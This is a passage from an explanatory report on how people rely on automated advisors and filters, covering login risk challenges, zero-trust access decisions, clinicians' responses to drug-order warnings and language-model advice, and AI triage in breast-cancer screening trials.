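| Challenge | Bots stopped | Phishers stopped | Targeted attackers stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tap "Yes" on a phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |
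| Code by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Code to a backup email address | 100% | 92% | too few cases |
| State the phone number on file | 100% | 26% | 50% |
| State the last login location | 100% | 10% | too few cases |

The figures for targeted attackers come from only 453 challenges on 214 accounts, and the 50% figure has a margin of error of 20 percentage points either way. The bot figures may be too favorable, since some bots only check whether a password works and never try to pass the challenge.

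Phishers often pass the last two challenges because a fake login page can ask for the same facts. The page can also ask for a texted code and pass it on before it expires. A phone prompt is harder to exploit because it shows the device and location of the person trying to log in, which may alert the victim. Physical security keys stopped every attack in the data, but there were very few cases.

Counting attacks that Google never challenged as well, its system protected over 99.99% of accounts from bots and 92% from phishers.

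The challenges caused some genuine users more than a short delay. Only 47.8% of challenged logins succeeded in the same session, although some of the failures may have been attackers. One reason genuine users fail, according to Google's security blog (2019), is that they don't have their phone at hand, which was true of 38% of the people challenged in one of Google's tests. But 97.3% of users got back in within a week, slightly more than the 95.8% of users asked only for a password.

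These figures change the cutoff for a challenge in the worked example. If the service loses $20 on each of the 2.7% of users who are not back within a week, a challenge is worthwhile when p is above 0.5%. If it loses $20 on everyone who fails in the first session, p must be above 5.4%. Both cutoffs are still below the 9.1% for outright refusal, but the advantage of a challenge is much smaller if users who fail once tend to give up. People need their email account badly enough to try again, but they may not need a shop account that badly.

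*How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023) uses newer field data from Microsoft. It covers 7,861 business accounts whose passwords had leaked in 2022 and where attackers had tried to use them. All the accounts had a second proof of identity, which stopped 98.6% of the attacks. Text-message codes failed 1.66% of the time, and Microsoft's authenticator app failed about 1% of the time.

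In 2025, Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* still reported that such proof can block over 99% of identity attacks. We can infer little about skilled attackers from this figure, because over 97% of identity attacks are attempts to guess passwords in bulk, according to Help Net Security's *What Microsoft’s 2025 report reveals about the new rules of engagement*.

### When the attacker gets in anyway

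An attacker can also wear down the person who answers the challenge. *Adaptive Authorization as a Second Line of Defense* (Alnour, Nuseibeh and colleagues, 2026) describes how someone with a stolen password broke into Uber in 2022 by triggering approval requests until the contractor who owned the account accepted one. Each suspicious login produces another prompt, so an attacker can deliberately cause this approval fatigue by trying to log in repeatedly. In another case, in 2023, attackers stole session tokens, which keep a user logged in, from files that customers had sent to the identity company Okta. They could then take over sessions in which the user had already passed every check.

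Alnour and colleagues therefore propose limiting what a risky session can do. A doctor who logs in from an ambulance over unsecured Wi-Fi may have no time for a second proof of identity. The system could let the doctor read the patient's profile and order tests, but not print reports or manage appointments. The limits apply equally to the real doctor and an impostor, since the system can't tell them apart, so administrators choose in advance how much functionality to give up. In six modeled hospital and industrial scenarios, this approach balanced risk and functionality better than standard role-based permissions. Nobody has yet shown how it works in a real hospital.

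### Fixed criteria or a weighted score

The same choices arise each time an employee opens a file or an application. NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* is a guide for organizations that want to check every request, even one from inside their own network. The decision point grants or denies access using a process the guide calls a "trust algorithm", and the guide allows two main kinds.

A criteria-based algorithm grants access only if the request meets every condition set for that resource, such as coming from a company laptop with current software. A score-based algorithm adds up weighted evidence and compares the total with a threshold. If the total is too low, the system can refuse access or reduce it, for example by letting the employee read a file but not change it.

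With a score, strong evidence on one point can make up for weak evidence on another. This helps an employee with a new phone, but it also helps an attacker who can fake the heavily weighted signals. An organization can guard against such attacks by making a few conditions mandatory whatever the score.

NIST also distinguishes algorithms that evaluate each request alone from those that consider the user's recent history. If someone in human resources usually opens 20 to 30 employee records a day and suddenly opens more than 100, each request may look normal by itself, and only an algorithm that uses history can detect the change. NIST prefers such algorithms where feasible, but warns that repeated demands for proof during normal work make a system hard to use. It also expects a tuning period in which the system denies some legitimate requests.

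*Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (2026) suggests that an organization first use the risk score as a signal for security analysts and later use it to trigger requests for stronger proof. The model would then move from advisor to filter without any change to the score.

### Reviewing who keeps access

Employees often keep permissions they no longer need, so many companies hold access reviews, in which a manager or group owner confirms who should still have access. In Microsoft's current version, reviewers can decide on each person themselves or accept the system's recommendations.

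Microsoft described these reviews as "often a checkbox exercise," in which long lists and little context lead to rubber-stamping. To fix this, it proposed the Access Review Agent, which recommended approval or denial for each employee and discussed the case with the reviewer in a chat. A fixed scoring method produced the recommendation from signals such as whether the employee had signed in recently, changed jobs or left the company. A language model only wrote the justification and ran the chat, and the reviewer made the final decision.

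The agent never got beyond a public preview, which Microsoft said it would remove on March 27, 2026, citing customer feedback. The company said it would use what it had learned in its ordinary access reviews. Its documentation does not include how often reviewers accepted the recommendations, so there is no public evidence that the agent reduced rubber-stamping. Fluent justifications could even have increased rubber-stamping, since explanations in the card-payment experiment made analysts more confident without improving their decisions.

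The agent also used decisions from earlier reviews as a signal. If a manager had approved someone's access without looking, that approval could count in favor of approving the same person next time. A high acceptance rate would be hard to interpret, because the recommendations might partly reflect the reviewers' old habits. A company could learn more by including a few employees whose access it knows is wrong and counting how often the reviewers remove that access.

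## Drug-order warnings: advice that clinicians override or follow too readily

Microsoft has not published how often reviewers accepted its agent's recommendations, but hospitals have published the equivalent figure for drug-order warnings for about two decades. When a doctor orders a drug on a computer, the prescribing system checks the order against the patient's record and warns of any problem it detects, such as an allergy, an excessive dose or a harmful interaction with another drug. *Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems* (Davis, 2005) describes a system in which specific rules trigger the warnings, and the physician can then proceed with the order, revise it, stop it or order more laboratory tests.

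Drug-order warning systems are advisors, but most use fixed rules rather than a learned model. A pharmacist can read and correct those rules one at a time, which isn't possible with a learned model. With either kind of system, a busy clinician has a few seconds to judge advice that is often wrong and can dismiss it with a click. The evidence on how clinicians respond to warnings should therefore apply to learned models better than the evidence on how accurate the warnings are.

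### How often clinicians override warnings

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies in which clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of warnings, depending on the study. In many of the studies, pharmacists or doctors then checked the patients' charts against guidelines and judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate.

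| Subject of the warning | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy to the drug | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Interaction between two drugs | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Risk to older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |
| Weak kidneys | 74–97% | 27–88% |

A high override rate doesn't show that clinicians are making mistakes. Two of the studies in the review looked at interaction warnings in intensive care in 2016. In one, by Rehr and colleagues, clinicians overrode about 87% of the warnings, and none of the overrides were appropriate. In the other, by Wong and colleagues, they overrode 92%, and 82% of the overrides were appropriate. Some of the difference in appropriateness may come from how strictly each team judged the overrides.

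Clinicians often override a warning without rejecting its advice. The most common reasons they gave were that they would monitor the patient and that the patient had tolerated the drug before. A doctor who keeps a risky combination but orders a blood test has used the warning, even though the hospital counts it as overridden. However, some clinicians may choose "will monitor" only because it is the quickest option.

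Clinicians override even the most serious warnings. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 "very severe" interaction warnings between 2019 and 2021. Pharmacists reviewed some of these overrides and recommended a change in only 3.2% of them. Many of the warnings were false alarms, because the system checked for interacting drugs over too long a period and did not account for patient details such as heart-rhythm measurements. One pairing of two kinds of blood thinner accounted for 49.8% of all the warnings.

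Fewer warnings probably mean a lower override rate, but the evidence is indirect. Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians who received more reminders per visit accepted fewer of them, but this was a correlation. In the primary-care practices studied in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, the system had already screened out many unimportant interaction warnings, and clinicians accepted 40% of the 24,849 that remained. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that physicians in a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 interaction warnings in 2020, which means they accepted about 8%. The setting alone could explain a gap of that size. In another study in the review by Poly and colleagues, doctors overrode 94% of interaction warnings in the emergency department and 57% on general wards.

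Some of the overrides that remained after screening were unsafe. In the primary-care study, researchers checked 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode most often, and judged nearly a third of these overrides inappropriate. Some of these put patients at risk of heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure.

### Turning a warning into a near-block

A hospital worried about bad overrides can make warnings harder to dismiss. *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* (Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues, 2015) describes a system at Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan that required physicians to enter a password to override a drug interaction warning.

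There is little good evidence on what any kind of warning achieves. The systematic review *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* covered 69 studies, of which only 13 were randomized trials. Only two of those trials hid the upcoming group assignments from the people enrolling participants, a standard protection against bias.

One trial tested what happens when a system moves from advising against drug orders to nearly blocking them. In 2006, Strom and colleagues randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two academic medical centers in Philadelphia to either a "nearly hard stop" or the usual practice. The warning was for patients who would receive both warfarin, a blood thinner, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Together the drugs can cause severe bleeding, according to AHRQ PSNet's summary of the trial.

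The near-block worked much better than the usual practice. According to Penn Medicine, 342 of about 8,826 prescriptions triggered a warning. After 57.2% of the warnings in the near-block group, clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, compared with 13.5% in the control group. If each group received about half of the warnings, the near-block stopped roughly 75 more orders than the usual practice would have.

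After six months, the university's ethics board stopped the trial because treatment had been delayed for four patients who needed one of the two drugs. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* describes delays of up to three days, although Penn Medicine reports that none of the four patients was harmed.

It is hard to judge whether the trial was doing more good than harm when the board stopped it. The main result counts orders, and nobody can identify the patients who avoided a bleed, whereas the four whose treatment was delayed are known. The trial does show that a false alarm can do more harm when it blocks an order. A clinician can dismiss a mistaken warning with a click, but a mistaken block can delay treatment for days. The false-block rate therefore matters even if the underlying rule is no less accurate than it was as a warning.

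Turning all existing warnings into blocks is therefore risky. At the teaching hospital with 38,409 very severe warnings, blocking would have stopped about 33,900 orders that prescribers chose to continue. Pharmacists would have objected to only about one in thirty of those orders, if the overrides they reviewed were typical.

### How often wrong advice overturns a right answer

Clinicians also follow advice that they should reject. Goddard (2012), in *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, reviewed 74 studies of this problem from medicine, aviation and other fields. Its clearest sign is a "negative consultation," in which a person answers correctly, consults the computer and switches to a wrong answer. This happened in 6% to 11% of cases in the four medical studies that reported it.

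The computer still helped on balance. In one of the four studies, by Friedman and colleagues, doctors gained the correct diagnosis in 12% of cases and lost it in 6%. Goddard also pooled four studies that compared people who saw wrong advice with people who saw none. Those who saw wrong advice made the corresponding error 54% of the time, compared with 42% for the others, a 26% higher risk (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%).

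Goddard then ran an experiment in which 26 British general practitioners chose a prescription for each of 20 written cases, saw a computer's advice and could change their answer. The advice was correct 70% of the time. Accuracy rose from 50.4% to 58.3%, because the doctors changed 13.1% of all prescriptions from wrong to right after seeing the advice and 5.2% from right to wrong.

That 5.2% understates how easily the doctors gave in, because most of the cases gave them no chance to make this mistake. The share of all cases in which wrong advice overturns a correct answer is

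reversals = w × c × d,

where w is the share of advice that is wrong, c is the chance that the clinician was right to begin with, and d is the chance that a clinician who was right gives in. Here w was 30%, and c was about 50% if the doctors were equally accurate on every kind of case. So d must have been about 34%. Doctors who were right gave up their answer about a third of the time when the computer contradicted them.

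A warning system can also mislead clinicians by failing to flag a dangerous order. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017), 120 senior medical students prescribed for nine fictional patients. Each patient's list of drugs included one dangerous order. In some cases the students had no warning system, in some they had one that was always right, and in the others they had one that missed the dangerous order and warned about a safe one.

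| | No system | Correct warnings | Incorrect warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous order missed | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Safe drug withheld | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

The researchers had told the students that the warnings were sometimes wrong and that they should always check the drug reference built into the system. Even so, the students' miss rate rose from about half without the system to more than three quarters when it failed to warn them. The students were inexperienced and no real patients were involved, so the rates in a hospital could differ considerably. But because the experiment included a comparison without the system, it shows that the students did worse when the system was wrong than when they had no system.

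### Physicians with flawed advice from a language model

Language models can give fluent reasons for wrong advice. Qazi and colleagues tested the effect of such advice in a 2025 randomized trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases. About 70% of participants consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

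Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free recommendations and 76.1% in the other group. If the whole loss came from the three cases with errors, the adjusted drop on those cases was about 28 points.

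However, no group worked without AI, so the trial measures the effect of the errors but can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. Some of the difference between the groups may simply be due to help that the second group did not receive.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) helps with this because it includes physicians' answers from before they saw any advice. In the study, 46 physicians in dermatology answered multiple-choice questions, first alone and then with a language model's answer and its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Seventeen of those 23 came from the 48 decisions in which the physician was right at first and the model was wrong. The physicians therefore gave in on 35% of such decisions, almost the same as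 the rate implied by Goddard's experiment with an older kind of system.

In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small 2026 experiment in which most participants were nurses, clinicians accepted half of the incorrect recommendations even though they reported trusting them less. By contrast, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, found no sign that physicians copied the chatbot's assessments. A classifier did barely better than chance at distinguishing notes by physicians who had the chatbot from notes by those who didn't. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but the test could easily miss a few patients for whom a doctor followed bad advice.

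### Remedies for following bad advice

The physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues followed advice too readily despite their training. All of them had been trained, so there was no untrained group to compare them with, and the training may still have helped somewhat.

Warning people about AI errors has also had a limited effect. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, people classified patterns of dark and light cells with help from an AI that was wrong about one type of pattern. They misclassified that type 32% of the time if warned that the AI could err and 35% if not, compared with 4% for people working without AI. The warning seemed to matter more in a later phase, when the error rates were 15% with it and 24% without.

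Explanations can also fail to protect clinicians from a model's errors. When Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians predictions from a deliberately biased model, their accuracy fell by about nine percentage points even when the predictions came with explanations, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. With a standard model and explanations, accuracy rose by more than four points.

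Citations have a similar weakness. In the dermatology study, when the model was right and the physician had been wrong, physicians adopted its answer 76.9% of the time if they thought a source supported it, and 34% of the time if they did not. When the model was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 decisions if they saw no support for the model's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they did. These samples are small, and physicians who already like an answer may judge its sources more generously. Still, the results suggest that citations make physicians more willing to accept an answer, even when it is wrong.

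A more demanding remedy is to make clinicians commit to an answer before they see the advice. *Calibrating Reliance*, by Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, combined experiments of this kind involving more than 300 medical professionals. When the AI disagreed with them, the clinicians kept their first answer 72% of the time. Those who were right kept their answer roughly five times as often as they gave it up. But those who were wrong also kept theirs about twice as often as they corrected it, so ignoring good advice was a bigger problem than following bad advice.

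These experiments had no group that saw the advice first, so we can't attribute the result to the order. The physicians in the dermatology study also answered first, and they still gave up a third of the right answers that the model contradicted. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues compared the two orders. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), physicians did better than with conventional resources whether the AI gave its opinion first or second. Requiring doctors to decide first may therefore not solve the problem, and it gives up any time they might have saved by starting from the model's answer.

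### Hiding low-value warnings

Hospitals can also reduce bad overrides by showing fewer warnings. Poly and colleagues suggest starting with warnings about allergies, duplicate drugs and hospital drug lists, because large shares of those overrides were appropriate. At the hospital where one pairing of blood thinners caused half of the very severe warnings, fixing the rule for that pairing could reduce bad overrides more than any model.

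A learned model could make finer distinctions by predicting which warnings matter for a particular patient. It would then filter another system's advice. The clinician would still decide about every warning on the screen, but the model's decision to hide a warning would be final.

Suppose a system shows 1,000 warnings, 50 of which should change the order, and clinicians act on half of those 50. A model then hides most of the warnings, including 10% of the important ones. Clinicians now see 45 important warnings, so they must act on at least 56% of them to prevent as many errors as before. In general, if clinicians used to act on a share a of the important warnings and the model hides a share s of them, the new share must be at least

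a ÷ (1 − s).

That seems achievable if clinicians ignored the warnings because of overload, but a hospital would have to measure it. The hospital would also need to keep showing a random sample of the warnings that the model would hide, much as Deng's scheme audits orders that a model would approve.

Hospitals have many records of past overrides, but a model trained on them to hide whatever clinicians usually override will also learn the clinicians' mistakes. In the intensive-care study by Rehr and colleagues, every override of an interaction warning was inappropriate, so such a model would have hidden most of the warnings that clinicians needed. The training data should come from pharmacists who have reviewed the charts, although this is much more expensive.

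### Why clinicians do both

A hospital's clinicians can override many warnings and still rely too much on the system, partly because the override rate covers only orders that trigger a warning. A doctor who dismisses nine warnings out of ten may still assume that an order is safe when no warning appears. To measure that kind of reliance, the hospital would have to look for dangerous orders that the system missed.

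How clinicians respond to advice also depends on whether they already have an answer. A drug warning interrupts a doctor who has just chosen a drug and often knows why, and dismissing it takes one click, as with approval prompts in software. A suggested diagnosis may arrive when the doctor is unsure, and checking it takes work. In Goddard's experiment, the doctors' confidence, their trust in the particular system and the difficulty of the case all influenced how often they switched. Expertise may matter for the same reason. The paper on the experiment with mostly nurses contrasts its results with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists judging skin images relied little on AI.

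The same people can make both mistakes on a single task. In the dermatology study, physicians rejected the model's correct advice in 61 of the 171 decisions (36%) where they had initially been wrong. When they had been right and the model was wrong, they gave up their answer 35% of the time. Telling them to trust the model more would lead them to reject less correct advice but accept more wrong advice. They would need a better way to recognize which answers were wrong, and the citations did not reliably provide one.

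The physicians would have scored higher by always accepting the model's answer. The model was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), while the physicians were right in 82.6% with its help. But these were multiple-choice questions, in which every error counts the same. Before letting such a model decide alone, a clinic would need to know whether the model's 92 errors would harm patients more than the physicians' 128.

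## Breast screening: the model decides how many people read the scan

Researchers have counted such errors among real patients in breast screening, including in one randomized trial of more than 100,000 women. European programs normally use double reading, in which two radiologists examine each mammogram (breast X-ray). Difficult cases can go to a consensus meeting, where radiologists decide together whether to recall the woman for more tests.

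A scan can be treated as a request to send a woman home. The miss rate is the share of women with cancer whom the program sends home, and the false-block rate is the share of women without cancer whom it recalls. Double reading keeps the miss rate down, but it requires two specialists for every scan. Specialists are scarce, and screening finds cancer in fewer than one woman in a hundred.

### The MASAI trial in Sweden

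The MASAI trial tested whether a model could decide which scans need a second radiologist (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). A commercial model called Transpara scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which were 7.2% of the total.

The model was therefore a filter for the second reader, since nobody reviewed its decision that one radiologist was enough. It was also an advisor to the radiologists, at least one of whom read every scan. They saw the score from the start and, at the end of their reading, could turn on marks that showed suspicious areas on scans scoring 8 or more. The researchers told them to recall women in the riskiest 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

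Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to standard double reading. It did so after the X-ray, so neither the women nor the staff who took the images knew which group each woman was in, but the radiologists did.

| | With the model | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analyzed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
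| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms.

The last row comes from the final results, published in January 2026. An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next scheduled screening, or within two years if no further screening is due. Some were visible on the scan and others grew later. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the model and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial aimed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and only just did. Lund University's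 *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents the result as 12% fewer interval cancers, but a difference that small could easily be chance.

The evidence that the model improved detection is stronger. Sensitivity is the share of all these cancers that screening found:

cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + interval cancers).

Sensitivity, the share of cancers found at screening, was 80.5% (338 of 420) with the model and 73.8% (262 of 355) without it. Most of that gain comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening rather than the 11 fewer interval cancers. In total, doctors diagnosed 65 more cancers in the model's group, although two randomly assigned groups should have roughly the same number. Some of the extra cancers are probably ones that standard screening would have found at the next round. Others may be overdiagnosis, meaning cancers that would never have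 harmed the woman. Most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes, and the mildest type of pre-invasive cancer did not increase, which suggests early detection rather than overdiagnosis. If so, the model's group should have fewer cancers at the next round.

### Who bears the cost of a low score

The researchers showed radiologists the score partly to bias them. Hernström and colleagues call this a "beneficial bias", meaning that readers should miss fewer cancers when they expect cancer and raise fewer false alarms when they don't. This uses the rare-target effect. But if a woman's cancer gets a low score, only one radiologist reads her scan, and the score gives that radiologist a reason not to expect cancer.

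The published totals do not show how often this mattered. In Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, Kristina Lång, who leads the trial, says the team is running the model on the control group's scans. The team can then compare how well radiologists read low-scoring scans with and without seeing the score.

Norwegian data suggest that many of the cancers that are hard for radiologists to detect are also hard for the model. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms*, the version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 45.0% of interval cancers. A newer version raised the first figure to 93.5% but did not change the second. Some interval cancers were not visible on the scan, so no reader could have caught them.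 The rest would often have had only one reader, who was likely to miss them.

Radiologists rejected many of the model's flags, recalling only 38.9% of the women in the riskiest 1%. Automatically recalling everyone with a score of 10 would have brought back about 3,800 women, while the radiologists recalled 1,110.

### Germany's PRAIM study

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) examines a different arrangement at 12 German sites, where two radiologists still read every scan. The model tagged the least suspicious scans, 56.7% of the total, as normal. It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious scans. If a radiologist judged one of these unsuspicious, the software displayed a warning, marked the area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

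The study covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists. After statistical adjustment, screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when at least one radiologist used the model and 5.7 when neither did. The recall rate was slightly lower when the model was used.

PRAIM was observational, so radiologists chose whether to use the model's viewer for each scan instead of having scans assigned at random. Some used it to get through the scans tagged normal and then switched to their usual software for the harder ones. That left more cancers among the scans read without the model. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by giving most weight to comparable scans, matched on the pair of readers and the model's tag. Before the correction the rates were 6.4 and 6.0, so the correction accounts for about half of the estimated benefit. The correction held up in many checks, but it can only balance differences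 that the researchers knew about and recorded. A study like this is good at showing how the arrangement runs across many sites and makes of machine, and what radiologists do with it.

The software showed its warning on 2,233 of the 260,739 scans in the AI group. Radiologists changed their assessment on 1,077 of these (48%), and 204 of those women had cancer. Another radiologist also read each scan and might have caught some of these cancers, so Eisemann and colleagues go too far when they write that the cancers would otherwise have been missed. Even so, one warning in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis. The acceptance rate is high compared with most drug-order warnings, perhaps because fewer than one scan in a hundred triggered a warning. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected warnings were right.

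The normal tag may have led radiologists to miss some cancers. They found 20 cancers among 154,891 normal-tagged scans in the AI group and 25 among 107,164 in the control group. At the control group's rate, the AI group would have had about 36. The numbers are small and unadjusted, so chance or differences between the radiologists could explain the gap. But automation bias would produce the same pattern, and radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged scans, compared with 30 on untagged ones.

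### Swayed readers in a successful trial

Experiments with deliberately wrong suggestions provide stronger evidence that radiologists are open to this bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI system, but the researchers had prepared these ratings themselves. In the main set of 40 scans, 12 suggestions were wrong.

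| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong.

A smaller experiment from July 2026 used a real commercial model. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that ten readers judged 60 cases alone, then judged them again with the model at least six weeks later. On the 14 cancers the model missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. But the readers did not simply follow the model, because on scans where it raised a false alarm, they were right more often with it (39%) than without it (21%).

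These results are compatible with MASAI's because the experiments are full of model errors, while in ordinary screening the model is usually right. Suppose the model misses a share m of cancers and its silence costs the reader 32 percentage points of sensitivity on them, as in the eye-tracking experiment that AuntMinnie describes. The reader still finds more cancers overall if sensitivity on the other cancers rises by more than

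32 × m ÷ (1 − m)

percentage points. If m is 10%, a rise of 3.6 points is enough. A trial can therefore succeed while its readers do much worse whenever the model is wrong. MASAI's totals also combine sixteen radiologists, so they could hide one who always follows the score.

### Do people and models together beat the better of the two?

MASAI and PRAIM compared radiologists who had a model with radiologists who didn't, and both showed that the model helped. Neither study had a group in which the model decided alone, so they don't show whether radiologists using the model did better than the model would have done by itself.

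In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) collected 106 experiments from many fields that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed the results as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. The combinations beat people alone (g = 0.64) but did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

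People and the AI together did better than either alone when people were the stronger of the two (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54). One set of experiments in the review shows both patterns with the same design. On bird photographs, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to distrust the AI.

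The same team's October 2026 update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers generative AI. AI agents found the studies and extracted the data from 420 papers, and people checked only small samples of their work. Human-AI combinations again beat people alone (g = 0.53) and did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35), though the second result rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results. The shortfall may be slightly overstated in both reviews, because they picked the better performer after seeing both scores, and some of its lead could be luck.

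In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 review, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. The update found better results where people and AI handled different parts of the task, though this is a correlation. A screening program could divide the work this way by letting the model clear the easy scans and leaving the rest to radiologists.

### Clearing scans with no reader

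*A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* gives the basic argument for letting a model remove scans from radiologists' workload. More than 99% of screening mammograms show no cancer, so radiologists spend most of their time reading normal scans. If the model removed the safest ones, radiologists would have more time for the rest, where cancer is more common and they are less likely to overlook it. Fewer women with normal scans would also be recalled.

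In PRAIM, radiologists found only 20 cancers in the AI group's normal-tagged scans, or one per 7,700 scans. At the average of 39 seconds per reading, two radiologists would spend a combined 170 hours or so to find each one. Radiologists also recalled about 94 women without cancer for every cancer they found in these scans. When Eisemann and colleagues modeled leaving the normal-tagged scans unread, detection was still 16.7% higher than with standard double reading, and recalls were 15% lower.

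Unlike fraudsters, patients do not try to deceive the model. Last year's error rate therefore predicts next year's more reliably for breast scans than for card payments, as long as the machines and the population stay similar.

*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2026) reports the best current evidence, from a trial in Córdoba, Spain. The trial used the same version of Transpara as MASAI, but under the AI strategy no human read the scans that scored 1 to 7. Two radiologists read the others with the model's help. The researchers also had all 31,301 scans double read in the standard way, so they could compare the two strategies on the same women.

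The AI strategy cut readings by 63.6% and found 228 cancers, compared with 198 for standard reading. The recall rate rose from 4.8% to 5.5%, which failed the trial's test for an acceptable increase. According to OncoDaily, the model cleared 19,917 scans, and 11 of them showed cancers that standard reading caught.

The 30 extra cancers came from scans that radiologists read with the model's help, so they are not evidence for removing the last reader. A program could have that benefit and still give every low-scoring scan one reader, as MASAI did. In Córdoba this would have taken 19,917 more readings and found at most 11 more cancers, or one per 1,800 readings, compared with one per 316 or so under standard double reading. Total readings would still have been about a third lower than under standard double reading. Whether the last reader is worth keeping depends on what else those radiologists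 could do with the time.

The trial could not measure how many interval cancers would follow each strategy alone, because every woman was screened with both. It therefore could not count cancers that both the model and the two radiologists missed.

Other objections concern what happens outside a trial. De Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening in multiple workflow settings*, ran a different model in a Scottish screening service. Because of an old software fault, 29% of women's scans never reached the model. It could not read 10.4% of the scans that did, because they fell outside its intended use. The clinic also made no changes to its X-ray machines during the study, since earlier work had suggested that such changes could affect the model. A program that relies on a model to clear scans would need enough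 radiologists on call to take over when the model stops working.

The cutoff may not transfer between clinics either. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's model on 115,973 past British mammograms. The model found 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist, but raised slightly more false alarms. A human reader is most likely to make a model's results worse when the model outperforms the reader, as it did here in finding cancers. But when the researchers ran the model on new scans at 12 sites, the data had shifted enough that they had to reset the cutoff.

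A screening program would notice such a shift late, since interval cancers take up to two years to appear. It could have radiologists read a random sample of the cleared scans, much as Deng proposed for card payments, but the errors are so rare that they would have to read about 15,000 scans and find no cancers to show with 95% confidence that the model misses no more than one per 5,000 cleared scans. The rare-target effect could also make the radiologists overlook some cancers in the sample.

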